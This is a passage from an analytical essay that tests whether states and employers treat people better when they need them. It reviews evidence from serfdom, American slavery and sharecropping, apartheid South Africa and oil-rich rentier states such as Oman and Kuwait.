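Here P is the price of the product, x is the amount a successful worker produces and u is the value of the worker's best alternative. A shortage of workers raises P, because less of the product reaches the market. It also raises u, because other employers want workers too. These invented numbers show how the same plague could free peasants in one region and bind them in another:

| | Value of a worker's output | Worker's best alternative | Gap |
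|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plague | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| After it, in the west | 13 | 11 | 2 |
| After it, in the east | 14 | 7 | 7 |

Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that eastern peasants had fewer and weaker towns to escape to, while western demand kept up the price of eastern grain. This is plausible, but they do not test it. Klein and Ogilvie's *Was Domar Right?* applied the model to data from 1757 on 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia. Villages with more land per worker had more coercion on balance, though the effect weakened as land became more abundant. All these villages already had serfdom, so the result is better evidence of how harshly landlords used it than of why it began.

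Free workers could also face coercion. Until 1875, workers in Britain could go to prison for breaking a contract. Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman, cited by Acemoglu and Wolitzky, found that employers prosecuted more workers when demand for labor was high.

Peters argues in *Government Finance and Imposition of Serfdom after the Black Death* that rulers had their own reasons to oppose serfdom, but that nobles wanted it and got it where the ruler had few other ways to pay for war. The 1653 bargain in Brandenburg, in which nobles voted money for an army and kept their power over peasants, fits this account well. The ruler's dependence on the nobles made life worse for the peasants. The nobles depended on the peasants in turn, but the peasants had no assembly like the nobles' in which to refuse demands as a group.

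### Slavery and its replacements in the American South

Domar thought the American South fitted his theory almost too easily. The region had vast fertile land and could grow valuable crops, but few free people would work there for someone else. After 1793 the cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from the seeds, made slavery far more profitable. By 1860 the South held about four million enslaved people.

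Duvenaud claims that being needed protects people, but the history of slavery suggests that this is true only when they are expensive to replace. Traders brought roughly 390,000 enslaved Africans to mainland North America, and by 1860 the enslaved population there was about ten times that number. They brought about 2.3 million to the British Caribbean, but fewer than 700,000 enslaved people were alive there when Britain's abolition law took effect in 1834. Disease explains part of the difference, but for many years Caribbean sugar planters also found it cheaper to buy new people than to keep families alive.

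Planters still needed workers after the Civil War ended slavery in 1865. That year Mississippi ordered Black residents to show written proof every January that they had a home or job. Sheriffs could hire out people who failed to pay a fine for vagrancy, and workers who quit before their contract ended lost the year's wages. Congress and the army overrode most such laws, and Black men gained the vote. But after federal troops stopped protecting Black voters in 1877, southern states brought back many of the same controls in laws that did not mention race.

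Some of these laws targeted rival employers, who could owe a large fine for hiring a worker already under contract. In a 2010 study, Naidu estimated that raising the fine by 13 dollars made a Black sharecropper 12 percent less likely to move. Sharecroppers farmed a landlord's plot for part of the crop, and most had to borrow for food and seed until the harvest. Alabama treated a worker who left with an unpaid advance as a swindler until the Supreme Court struck down its law in 1911. Many sharecroppers still changed farms every year or two, so these controls restricted them much less than slavery had.

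Prisoners had even less protection. Southern states leased convicts, most of them Black and many guilty only of petty offences, to mines, railways and plantations. In Mississippi, 126 of 735 Black convicts died in 1882. A slaveholder often lost more than a thousand dollars when a field hand died, but a company that leased a convict could ask the state for another. Alabama was the last state to end the system, in 1928.

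Southern states also used poll taxes and literacy tests to take the vote from Black citizens. The number of registered Black voters in Louisiana fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. Disenfranchisement made it easier for planters to control local courts and sheriffs, but the need for labor was only one motive. Democrats also wanted to stop poor Black and white farmers from uniting against them, and the poll tax excluded many poor white men too.

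Black southerners gained a much better alternative during the First World War, when northern factories lost their supply of European immigrants. About half a million moved north between 1916 and 1920. Officials in Macon, Georgia, tried to stop them by charging labor recruiters $25,000 for a licence and demanding references from dozens of local ministers and businessmen. Some employers raised wages instead. Richard Hornbeck and Naidu found that after the great Mississippi flood of 1927 drove many Black families away for good, landowners in flooded counties bought machinery sooner than those in similar counties nearby.

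### Why cotton planters fought federal welfare

Cotton planters also had reasons to block federal aid to their workers. Alston and Ferrie (1985) argue in *Labor Costs, Paternalism, and Loyalty in Southern Agriculture* that southern legislators resisted welfare programmes in the 1930s to keep farm labor cheap and dependent on landlords.

Southern planters gave loyal workers credit, medical care, help with the law and protection from violence. *Paternalism in Agricultural Labor Contracts in the U.S. South* (Alston and Ferrie 1993) describes this as an unwritten contract. Sharecroppers worked on scattered plots where planters could not easily watch them, but a family that risked losing its planter's protection would work hard without an overseer. Their later book adds that workers valued this protection because they lacked civil rights. Planters therefore had an interest in keeping them without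 rights or public help.

The South elected almost only Democrats to Congress, where they stayed for decades and chaired powerful committees. The Social Security Act of 1935 left farm workers and domestic servants out of old-age and unemployment insurance. This excluded about two-thirds of Black workers and, in absolute numbers, even more white workers. In 1943 southern members also helped gut the Farm Security Administration, which lent money to tenants and tried to get them better contracts.

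Machines picked about 8 percent of American cotton in 1950, half of it in 1960 and nearly all of it by 1970. With machines picking the cotton, planters had little to gain from paternalism. In a review of Alston and Ferrie's *Southern Paternalism and the American Welfare State*, Collins suggests that planters may even have wanted the government to support old and poor workers they felt responsible for. In 1964, committees led by southerners let through the Food Stamp Act and the Economic Opportunity Act, a central part of President Lyndon Johnson's campaign against poverty.

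On this account, public services grew because a powerful group needed workers less. But Congress had already brought farm workers into Social Security in stages between 1950 and 1956, before machines picked most of the crop. The South's cities were also growing, and nearly 40 percent of Black adults in the region had registered to vote by the time Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965. Collins points out that paternalism is hard to measure, which makes it hard to test how much it mattered. If few planters gave their workers much help, the wish to keep wages low explains their opposition to welfare just as well.

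Many planters and officials did not help the people whose work they no longer needed. In late 1962, after a drive to register Black voters, officials in Leflore County, Mississippi, stopped distributing federal surplus food to about 20,000 people. The same year, segregationists in several southern states bought one-way bus tickets to send Black families north. Local white leaders had less need for Black workers and were increasingly afraid of Black voters. The planters' loss of interest removed an obstacle to federal programmes, but those programmes could reach displaced workers because northern politicians, civil rights groups and others wanted them to.

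### Cheap labor under apartheid

South Africa's gold lay deep underground in low-grade ore, so mining companies needed hundreds of thousands of cheap workers to make a profit. The government helped supply them. A 1913 law restricted Black landownership to about 7 percent of the country, a share the government later raised to about 13 percent, and cash taxes pushed men to look for paid work. Pass laws required Black people to carry documents that showed where they could live and work. Between 1916 and 1984, the authorities made more than 17 million arrests or prosecutions under these laws.

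In a 1972 article, the sociologist Harold Wolpe explained how this kept wages down. Miners' families stayed in rural reserves and grew part of their own food, so employers could pay less than a family needed to live on. As farming in the overcrowded reserves declined, the families needed more money. Wolpe saw apartheid, which the National Party introduced from 1948, as a harsher system for keeping labor cheap despite that need.

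Wolpe's theory does not easily account for employers who disliked the rules. Many manufacturers wanted to train Black workers for skilled jobs that the law reserved for white people. White workers, who could vote, wanted to keep those jobs. In 1922 white miners rebelled when companies planned to replace some of them with lower-paid Black workers. The army crushed the revolt, but a new government elected two years later protected white jobs. The state depended on white voters as well as Black labor.

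Black miners in South Africa gained little from being needed until the 1970s. The economist Francis Wilson found that their real wages were no higher in 1969 than in 1911. The mining companies recruited jointly, so they did not compete for workers, and by the early 1970s about four-fifths of the Black workforce came from other countries. Then Malawi's president withdrew his country's miners after a plane crash killed more than 70 of them in 1974, and fewer men came from Mozambique after it became independent in 1975. Black miners' real wages more than doubled during the decade. A rising gold price helped companies afford the increase, but they also had to compete with other employers for South African workers.

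### From the Durban strikes to the miners' defeat

In January 1973 about 2,000 workers at a Durban brickworks walked out over pay. Within three months, between 60,000 and 100,000 people in and around the city had gone on strike, almost all illegally. The strikers worked in textile mills and other factories where employers could not quickly replace everyone, and they often refused to name leaders whom the police could arrest. Most won small raises, and their success encouraged people to build new unions.

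The government first offered Black workers committees inside their own factories, but Black unions kept growing. In 1977 it appointed a commission under the labor lawyer Nic Wiehahn. In 1979 the commission warned that unregistered Black unions operated with fewer legal controls than registered white ones. It recommended letting the Black unions register, and a law passed that year allowed this. The government granted this right partly because it hoped to manage a movement it could no longer easily suppress.

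The unions used the reform to grow well beyond what the government had intended. By 1987 COSATU, the largest federation, had more than 700,000 members. That August its miners' union called a strike over wages, and an estimated 200,000 to 340,000 miners stopped work. The companies dismissed some 50,000 strikers, and at least nine people died. After three weeks the union accepted the wage offer it had earlier rejected.

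### How much labor had to do with the end of apartheid

South Africa's government repealed the pass laws in 1986. In February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk lifted the ban on the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, and all adults could vote in the April 1994 election.

The economy's need for Black labor can't by itself explain when Black South Africans won the vote, because the mines had needed that labor for a century. But by the 1980s, far more Black people worked in factories and lived permanently in cities, and many had joined a union, so they could disrupt the economy in ways their parents could not. In August 1992, when talks between the government and the ANC had broken down, millions of people stayed away from work for two days, and the talks resumed the next month. But the miners' defeat shows that employers could still win a long fight. Gold mines also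 cut their workforce from about 530,000 in 1987 to fewer than 400,000 in 1994, so miners won the vote while the industry's need for them was falling.

Foreign pressure made apartheid more expensive. In 1985 Chase Manhattan and other banks refused to renew short-term loans, the currency collapsed and South Africa suspended some debt payments. The United States imposed broad trade sanctions the next year. The economist Philip Levy argued in 1999 that trade sanctions probably did little to end apartheid, and gave more weight to its internal costs and the fall of communism. The banks' decision probably hurt South Africa more than the sanctions did, but the banks made it largely because unrest had made lending look risky.

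The ANC's guerrillas never came close to defeating the army, but the uprising that began in Black townships in 1984 did much more economic damage. *Landowners and Democracy* (Albertus 2017) draws on the political scientist Elisabeth Wood's argument that the mounting costs of insurgency in El Salvador and South Africa persuaded business leaders to accept democracy. In Wood's account, unrest was costly because the wealthy still needed the people who were rebelling. A ruling group that could run its mines and farms without their labor would have lost less by resisting democracy.

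The collapse of communism best explains why de Klerk acted when he did, less than three months after the Berlin Wall fell. The ANC had lost its main foreign backer, and white voters had less reason to fear that the ANC would seize their property. This lowered c, the expected cost of conceding in the earlier decision rule. Albertus notes that mining and farming interests also played a large part in drafting the 1993 constitution, and used it to protect property and limit the next government's power. Still, the end of the Cold War would hardly have made a secure government give up its monopoly on power.

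Labor pressure therefore explains the union reforms of 1979 much better than it explains the vote. For the vote, it was one cause among several, and it had most of its effect in combination with unrest in the townships.

### Tractors, landowners and democracy

The American sociologist Barrington Moore argued in *Social Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (1966) that democracy was unlikely where landowners relied on labor-repressive farming, in which law or force stops workers from leaving and keeps their labor cheap. If he was right, employers who no longer need many workers should no longer need an autocracy to control them.

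Albertus tested a broader version of Moore's claim with data going back to 1930. He measured the share of a country's families who worked in farming but did not own their land. This share ranged from 0.1 percent in the United States in the early 2000s to 73.2 percent in Iraq in the early 1950s, with a mean of 21.6 percent and a standard deviation of 15.3 points. These families depended on employers or landlords for their living, though not all of them were coerced.

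Before controls, a rise of two standard deviations made a democracy an estimated 24 percent more likely to break down. Albertus also reports that such a rise went with a drop of 22 points on the Polity index, which rates democracy from 0 to 100, and of 8.9 percentage points in the share of adults who could vote. Those last two figures seem too high, because multiplying his coefficients by two standard deviations gives about 16 and 6 points. The published figures match a rise of about 43 percentage points, which is twice the mean, so he may have doubled the mean instead of the standard deviation. The link remains statistically strong either way, and it comes from comparing countries with themselves over time.

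The pattern changed in the 1970s:

| Effect of more labor-dependent farming | Before 1974 | After 1974 |
|---|---|---|
| On autocracies becoming democratic | No detectable link | More likely, though the evidence is weak |
| On democracies breaking down | More likely | No detectable link |

Albertus found that landowners' fear explained this change better than their ability to move money abroad. Labor-dependent farming was less harmful to democracy, or even favorable to it, where neighboring countries were redistributing land or there was civil conflict at home. Dictators had often seized estates without much resistance from courts or parliaments, so some landowners preferred a democracy whose rules they could help write. Democracies with more labor-dependent farming were also more likely to keep a constitution from an earlier dictatorship, through which landowners had limited what workers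 could do with their new votes.

Machines could make landowners less hostile to democracy without frightening them. Samuels and Thomson argue in *Lord, Peasant … and Tractor?* (2021) that labor-saving technology reduces landowners' need to control workers, so that democracy becomes more likely to emerge and survive. They compared the number of tractors per hectare with the level of democracy. Samuels and Thomson's appendix includes these estimates for one index of electoral democracy, all of which compare each country with itself:

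| What the model allows for | Countries | Estimated effect of tractors |
|---|---|---|
| No other influences | 160 | 0.56 |
| Income, democracy in the region and labor-dependent farming | 70 | 0.35 |
| Income, democracy in the region and family farms | 135 | 0.21 |
| Income, democracy in the region and changes common to all countries in a year | 141 | 0.12 (not significant) |

The appendix doesn't state the units, so the numbers are more useful for comparison with one another than as measures of size. The last row matters most because tractors and democracy both spread around the world in the second half of the twentieth century, and most of the link disappears after allowing for such shared trends. Countries with more tractors also tend to be much richer. The theory may still be right, but the evidence for it is weaker than the first row suggests.

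Displaced farm workers may also have pushed for change. In Brazil, *The Green Revolution is Not Always Bloodless* (2024) finds that municipalities with more tractors had more land invasions, in which poor people occupy land they don't own. The study uses the ruggedness of the land, which makes tractors harder to use, to help judge whether tractors caused the invasions. If machines caused unrest elsewhere too, landowners' fear could partly explain the link between tractors and democracy, as in Albertus's results. Samuels and Thomson's figures can't distinguish landowners who no longer needed to control workers from those who feared them.

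### Forcing people to do skilled work

A defender of the dependence thesis can reply that force worked in these cases only because the work was simple and easy to check. Stefano Fenoaltea made a version of this argument in 1984, distinguishing work that needs effort from work that needs care. People can work hard when they are afraid, but fear makes them worse at delicate tasks.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky reach a similar conclusion with a model in which a worker who becomes more useful to a coercive employer faces more coercion, because the employer has more to gain from it. Workers therefore have good reason to learn skills they could use elsewhere. They may even damage the employer's equipment, and they avoid learning skills that help only that employer. The model thus predicts little coercion in jobs that need long training for one employer.

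Skilled slaves are a difficult case for this reply. Domar noted that many enslaved people in the South were trained in crafts. In 1847 the Tredegar Iron Works in Richmond, Virginia, dismissed striking white ironworkers and replaced them with enslaved men. The historian Charles Dew describes in *Bond of Iron* (1994) how another Virginia ironmaster paid his enslaved workers for output above a weekly quota, and some used the money to buy clothes, coffee or furniture. Skilled work did get them better treatment, as the defender would expect, but their owner could still sell them or their children.

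Cotton farming is also hard to reconcile with the idea that workers gain rights when their work is hard to supervise. Alston and Ferrie argue that planters found it hard to supervise tenants on scattered plots, yet the planters responded with private favors and fought to keep those tenants without rights. The difficulty of supervision also changed with how planters organised the work, although the crop was the same, so it can't be judged from the type of work alone.

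The Soviet Union locked up engineers to make them design weapons. From about 1930 the secret police ran prison laboratories, which inmates called sharashkas. Andrei Tupolev, the country's leading aircraft designer, developed the Tu-2 bomber in one after his arrest in 1937. Prisoners in sharashkas had better food and warmer beds than those in ordinary labor camps, and they could hope for early release if a design succeeded. They also knew that the guards could send them back to a camp.

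The engineers could easily have hidden their best ideas, but the police could see whether a plane flew well. Rewards also motivated individual prisoners, much as signing bonuses now bring Russia soldiers without giving them political rights. The laboratories show that a state can get difficult creative work from people it has locked up. They don't prove that forced engineers did as well as free ones would have, and the Soviet government relied on privileged free scientists for most of its research. Sergei Korolev nearly died in a Kolyma gold mine before the police moved him to Tupolev's prison design office in 1940. They released him in 1944, and 13 years later he led the team that launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.

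## Oil revenue and the treatment of citizens

A government funded mainly by oil can manage with little tax or work from its citizens, because a small workforce, much of it often foreign, can produce most of its income. Slaveholders and mining companies were in nearly the opposite position, and forced people to work because they needed their labor. Oil states are therefore the closest thing today to a test of how governments treat people they don't need.

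### What oil money might do to politics

A rentier state draws much of its income from rent, meaning payments far above the cost of production. The economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the term its modern meaning in a 1970 essay on Iran. His main political point, as Smith and Waldner summarise it in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, is that a government with a large income from abroad can grow without taxing its people, and can afford both to bribe pressure groups and to coerce dissidents.

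In the 1987 volume that Kulveit and colleagues cite, Hazem Beblawi added that the money must go directly to the state and be produced by only a few people. Coffee-exporting countries don't fit this definition, because coffee needs many workers and most of the money goes to private growers and traders. Scholars summed up the theory by reversing the American colonists' slogan to "no representation without taxation".

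The theory contains three mechanisms: people who pay no tax may demand less of their government, the government can buy loyalty with jobs, subsidies and free services, and it can spend oil money on police and soldiers. Only the first is about the ruler's need for citizens. A ruler has reason to use the other two only if citizens can still cause trouble.

Under the earlier decision rule, oil revenue makes people's contribution less valuable to a ruler who already has plenty of money, but it also makes both concessions and coercion easier to afford. The rule doesn't determine which of these effects will be strongest, and scholars have predicted neglect, generosity and repression.

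### The first worldwide test

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested the theory on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He compared the value of each country's fuel exports, as a share of its economy, with its score on a 0-to-10 democracy scale five years later. A rise of one standard deviation in oil exports went with a drop of 0.49 points. The estimated loss for a country as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Angola was about 1.5 points. Exports of food and other farm products had no such effect, as Beblawi's definition suggests.

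The same amount of oil seemed to do more harm in a poor country. For a country of 20 million people that began exporting $10 billion of oil a year, the model predicted a loss of 0.93 points if income per person had been $800, but only 0.16 if it had been $8,000.

To find out why, Ross added measures of the possible mechanisms one at a time. If a mechanism explained part of the link between oil and autocracy, adding it should make the estimated effect of oil smaller:

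| Measure added | Change in the estimated effect of oil |
|---|---|
| Share of revenue from taxes on income, profits, goods and services | 17% smaller |
| Government spending on wages, goods and services | 7% smaller |
| Government's share of the economy | None |
| Military spending | 6% smaller |
| Soldiers as a share of the workforce | 7% larger |

Taxes explained more of the link than the other factors, but left most of it unexplained. The tax measure may also be misleading, because it can include what foreign oil companies pay on their profits. Ross found a link between taxes and democracy with a lag of one year, but not with a lag of two or three. He takes this to mean that people respond to tax increases right away or not at all, whereas parliaments in Europe grew slowly.

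Ross also mentioned in a footnote that oil had no significant effect when the model compared each country with itself over time. The main result might therefore have come from lasting differences between oil states and other countries, such as their colonial history.

### Comparing oil states with their own past

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) based their challenge on this kind of comparison, using data going back to 1800. They found that countries did not become more autocratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. In many of their tests, resources seemed to help democracy. They also examined each of 53 resource-reliant countries separately. More resource income went with less democracy in eight of them and more democracy in 19, while the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

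Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that a country's own past can't show what would have happened to it without oil. Suppose, with invented scores, that an oil state rises from 30 to 40 on a democracy scale while similar countries without oil rise from 30 to 60. The oil state has become more democratic, but without oil it might have scored 20 points higher. Haber and Menaldo had made some comparisons with countries that lacked natural resources, but Andersen and Ross thought that combining two centuries of data in one estimate hid a recent change.

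Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poor countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept new contracts. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that these changes raised the governments' share of the profits from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. Oil had also been a minor source of income almost everywhere. In 1949 only four countries produced more than $100 worth of oil per person, in 2007 dollars, compared with 49 in 2006.

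Using Haber and Menaldo's data, they calculated the chance that a country would become democratic in a given year:

| Period | Oil producers | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.74% | 1.67% |
| 1981–2002 | 1.56% | 3.70% |
| 1981–2002, counting only producers of more than $500 per person | 0.74% | 3.51% |

The rate for oil producers as a whole hardly changed, while the rate for other countries more than doubled. Oil seems to have helped autocrats survive a period in which many others fell. Nationalisation may be the reason, but Andersen and Ross acknowledge they can't prove it without better data. Other possible reasons are that oil prices soared in the 1970s and that the fall of communism later removed many dictators who had little oil.

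The result held when they compared countries with their own past and allowed for worldwide changes in each year, but its size depends on when the change is assumed to have begun. Assuming it began after 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by about 1 point out of 100 over five years. Assuming it began after 1984, the drop was 4.7 points. They report smaller long-run effects, but this looks like a slip, because the effect of a permanent rise in income builds up over time in their model. By their coefficients, the 1-point drop should grow to about 2.5 points.

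Even by these larger estimates, oil accounted for only about 4.5 percent of the variation over time in the democracy scores of oil-rich autocracies after 1984.

### Discoveries and geology

Governments influence how much oil they produce. A democracy with secure property rights may attract more drilling, and a dictator who has ruined other industries may rely more on oil. Several researchers therefore use facts about oil that politicians can't easily control.

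Tsui (2011), in *More Oil, Less Democracy*, estimated oil's effect on democracy from the timing and size of discoveries. Three decades after a country found 100 billion barrels, roughly what Iraq started with, its democracy score was almost 20 percentage points lower than expected. Very few countries have that much oil. If the effect is proportional, finding 10 billion barrels would lower the score by about 2 points.

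Tsui's estimates became less precise when he measured oil per person instead of total oil. This matters for the dependence thesis because oil per person better indicates whether a government can do without taxes. If rulers respond to total oil, they may be holding on to power because they have more to lose, whether or not the state needs its taxpayers.

In *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development*, Cassidy (2019) used an even more distant cause of oil production, the sedimentary basins in which petroleum can form. He found that oil production hindered democracy and raised corruption and average income. It also slowed the growth of states' ability to collect taxes, as rentier theory predicts.

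*Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, by O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, found no robust long-run link between oil income and political freedom, using several statistical methods and three measures of freedom. In a 2014 meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies, the political scientist Anar Ahmadov found a negative link between oil and democracy overall, but it varied between regions.

Oil seems to have had a different political effect in Latin America than in the Middle East. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports Thad Dunning's finding that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democratic than those without it. Smith and Waldner argue that any political resource curse is almost entirely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They think the small Gulf states distort worldwide comparisons. Larger neighbours might have absorbed several of these states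 if oil had not given Britain a reason to protect them, and the data would then have contained fewer oil-rich autocracies. When Smith and Waldner correct for this, they no longer find a curse.

The findings differ partly because the studies measure different things. A study of average democracy scores, such as Ross's first one, combines oil's effect on dictatorships with its effect on democracies. According to Tsui's own summary, *More oil, less democracy* (Naked Capitalism, 2011), oil discoveries had essentially no effect on countries that were already democratic. *Oil discoveries and democracy* reaches a similar conclusion by comparing countries that found large amounts of oil with similar ones that did not. In a later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), Ross claims only that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer.

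The best-supported claim is that oil probably helps some autocrats stay in power. There is little evidence that it usually turns democracies into dictatorships. The title of a Center for Global Development paper, *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, suggests that the effect can reverse when oil production declines. None of these results shows whether oil has this effect because rulers need taxpayers less or because they are better able to buy support or repress opponents.

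### Life in five oil states

Countries that receive large oil incomes treat their people very differently. The income and health figures in this table are rounded from World Bank and United Nations estimates for 2022 or 2023:

| | GDP per person | Deaths before age five per 1,000 births | Political rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | $88,000 | 2 | Free elections decide who governs |
| United Arab Emirates (UAE) | $50,000 | 5 | Hereditary rulers; voters they select choose half of an advisory council |
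| Kuwait | $34,000 | 9 | Hereditary emir; elected parliament with real powers until he suspended it in 2024 |
| Oman | $22,000 | 10 | Hereditary sultan; elected chamber with limited powers |
| Equatorial Guinea | $7,000 | 73 | Same president since 1979; ruling coalition holds every seat in the lower house |

The income figures understate what the Gulf governments can spend on each citizen, because they are averaged over the whole population. About nine in ten people in the UAE and seven in ten in Kuwait are foreigners, and the governments reserve the most generous benefits for citizens. Kuwaiti and Emirati citizens pay no personal income tax and get free schooling, free health care and help with housing. Most employed Kuwaitis work for the government.

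Citizens of Kuwait and the UAE receive better public services than many taxpayers elsewhere. Drago and Laine's claim that such states have no incentive to invest in their people fits these two countries poorly, but it fits Equatorial Guinea much better. President Teodoro Obiang's family and associates have taken much of that country's oil wealth, and in 2017 a French court convicted his son, the vice-president, of embezzlement.

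### Why Oman built schools

Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, ask why Oman's government shared its oil money while Equatorial Guinea's did not, even though both countries earned about the same per person from oil and other resources between 1995 and 2014. They think oil rulers normally keep the money for a small circle, because educated citizens add little to the ruler's income and may become a threat. In their view, rulers spend widely when a mass movement is trying to overthrow them and better services might reduce its support.

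Oman under Sultan Said bin Taimur fits the first part of this argument. Oil revenue was rising in the 1960s, but the 1968 budget gave 75 percent to defence, 1.3 percent to health and 0.8 percent to education. "This is why you lost India, you educated the people," the sultan told British diplomats.

A rebellion began in Dhofar, in southern Oman, in 1965. By 1968 its leaders were Marxists who wanted to overthrow monarchies across the Gulf, and a second movement soon organised young people in the rest of the country. British officials doubted that the sultan could last beyond 1971. In July 1970, after the second movement attacked the armed forces, the sultan's son Qaboos deposed him with British support.

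Qaboos's first decisions included providing schools, clinics and water supplies. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools rose from three to 68 by 1973. British records show that he and his advisers saw development as a way to prevent revolution. Oil revenue let him pay for both this development and the army, and defence and security still took 45 percent of a much larger budget in 1975. The government had defeated the rebels by 1976.

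The contrast between Oman and Equatorial Guinea is inexact. Eibl and Hertog report that child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell from 263 to 109. The two measures differ, but the gap is too large for that to explain it. Oman had also been exporting oil since 1967, whereas large-scale production in Equatorial Guinea began only in the mid-1990s, so its government had no oil money to share for more than half of the period.

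Eibl and Hertog's worldwide test does not depend on these two countries. For each oil-rich country with a strong movement against its government, they estimated what would have happened without the movement, using data from countries that had not faced one. Where the movement wanted to take over the central government, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher than estimated over the next 15 years, and access to health care and education became more equal. They found no consistent improvement in oil-poor countries, or where the movement wanted to form a separate state.

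The result held without the Middle Eastern cases, but not for religious or far-right movements, perhaps because those movements demanded less redistribution. Revolts don't happen at random, so countries that faced them may have differed in other ways. Repression also increased after these movements appeared, which suggests that rulers used schools and clinics alongside force.

This is evidence that rulers serve citizens out of fear rather than need. Sultan Said would have been relieved if the rebels had vanished, and his income would hardly have changed. Drago and Laine quote Eibl and Hertog's prediction that rulers of oil states will normally enrich themselves and neglect their people. They leave out the next passage, where Eibl and Hertog say that serious threats change this, though they briefly make the same point themselves.

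Money also matters. Eibl notes in *Why are there different welfare states in the Middle East and North Africa* that all the Gulf governments with abundant resources and scarce labor built generous welfare systems. Since all of them also faced hostile movements at some point, the Gulf alone can't show which condition mattered more. Still, rulers there seem to respond to danger. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in extra spending, and Oman's Sultan Qaboos promised 50,000 jobs after protests in his country.

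### Votes without taxes, and taxes without votes

Kuwait only partly supports the idea that rulers grant representation in return for taxes. Before oil, its rulers relied on customs duties and loans from merchants, who had some influence in return. The political scientist Jill Crystal found that oil made the rulers less accountable to the merchants. Yet from 1963 Kuwait had an elected parliament that could question ministers and force them out, even though its citizens paid no income tax.

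In *The Wages of Oil* (2014), Michael Herb attributes Kuwait's parliament largely to the threat from Iraq, which claimed Kuwait as soon as it became independent in 1961. The emir wanted support at home and abroad, and agreed to a constitution in 1962. After Iraq invaded in 1990, the ruling family promised leading Kuwaitis in exile that it would restore parliament, which it had suspended in 1986. Elections followed in 1992. In both cases the emir needed his people's loyalty but not their money. This supports the view that states serve citizens because they need them, though rentier theory focuses on the need for taxes.

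Parliament did not necessarily make Kuwait better run. Herb argues that most Kuwaiti citizens gain little from private business, because the state employs them and foreigners fill most private jobs. Business growth also crowds their roads and strains their public services, so their representatives have often preferred higher public salaries to new industries. In the UAE, where citizens have much less say, ruling families and business owners promoted rapid growth and brought in millions of foreign workers, which made citizens a small minority of the population.

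Kuwaitis' political rights also proved easy to take away. In May 2024 the emir suspended parliament for up to four years, and the government has since stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, including many women who had gained it through marriage.

Other Gulf governments have started to tax people without offering them more say. Saudi Arabia and the UAE introduced a 5 percent value-added tax in 2018, and Saudi Arabia raised its rate to 15 percent in 2020. Rice University's *Mideast energy subsidy reforms succeed against the odds* (2019) describes research by Jim Krane, who argues that such tax rises and cuts to fuel subsidies defy rentier theory, which predicted that governments would fear demands for accountability if they broke the bargain. But sales taxes are easy to overlook, as the earlier experiments with shoppers showed. A more visible tax would test the theory in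 2028, when Oman plans to introduce a 5 percent income tax on people earning more than 42,000 rials (about $109,000) a year.

### Workers without citizenship

Gulf economies can do without most of their citizens' work but would stop without migrants. Foreigners build the roads, clean the offices and care for the children, and they hold nearly all private-sector jobs in Kuwait and the UAE. But dependence alone does not bring rights, and these migrants are less protected than citizens. Very few of them can ever become citizens, and governments can deport people who organise a strike.

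Employers control migrants mainly through the sponsorship system, or *kafala*, which ties a migrant's permission to live in the country to an employer. Some governments have loosened it. In 2011 the UAE began to let many workers change jobs at the end of a contract without their employer's permission. Suresh Naidu, Yaw Nyarko and Shing-Yi Wang found that the reform raised earnings by more than 10 percent for workers whose contracts had ended. These workers had been just as useful before the reform, but they had lacked a better alternative. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also stress this condition in their model of forced labor.

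Gulf economies need migrants, but employers can usually replace any one of them by recruiting in India, Bangladesh, Nepal or Egypt. Gulf states have even replaced whole communities. Kuwait had about 400,000 Palestinian residents in 1990, many of them teachers, engineers and officials. Palestinian leaders sided with Iraq in the Gulf War, and afterwards Kuwait forced out most of the Palestinians who had stayed and refused to let back those who had left. Kuwait lost many skilled workers, but the government could afford to hire others.

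### Guards from abroad

A ruler with oil revenue who needs few workers still needs people to guard the palace and the oil fields. Bahrain's royal family has met this need without becoming more dependent on most citizens. The family is Sunni, and it largely keeps Shia citizens, who are the majority, out of the security forces. It has recruited police and soldiers from Pakistan, Jordan, Syria and Yemen, and given some of them citizenship. These men owe their jobs and homes to the ruler and are unlikely to have relatives among protesters.

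In February 2011, tens of thousands of people demonstrated in Bahrain's capital for political reform. The next month, about 1,000 Saudi troops and 500 Emirati police arrived to support the government while its own forces cleared the protest camp. Bahrain's rulers had to depend on foreign governments as well as foreign recruits, but both had reasons to resist the protesters' demands.

Serving in the army or police has not always brought local people rights. Before 1990, stateless residents known as *bidun* made up much of the lower ranks of Kuwait's army and police. The government dismissed most of them after the Iraqi occupation, and roughly 100,000 *bidun* still lack citizenship. The UAE began conscripting male citizens in 2014, and a missile killed dozens of Emirati soldiers in Yemen the following year. The government honoured the dead and helped their families, but the partly elected Federal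 National Council remained advisory.

### Norway was democratic before it found oil

Norway had an elected parliament from 1814, ministers who needed parliament's confidence from 1884, and votes for nearly all men from 1898 and for women from 1913. These institutions were in place when drillers found the first major oil field in Norwegian waters in 1969, so voters and officials could decide how to use the money. They taxed oil companies heavily and, from 1996, put much of the income into a public fund. A rule adopted in 2001 limits how much of the fund governments should spend in a normal year.

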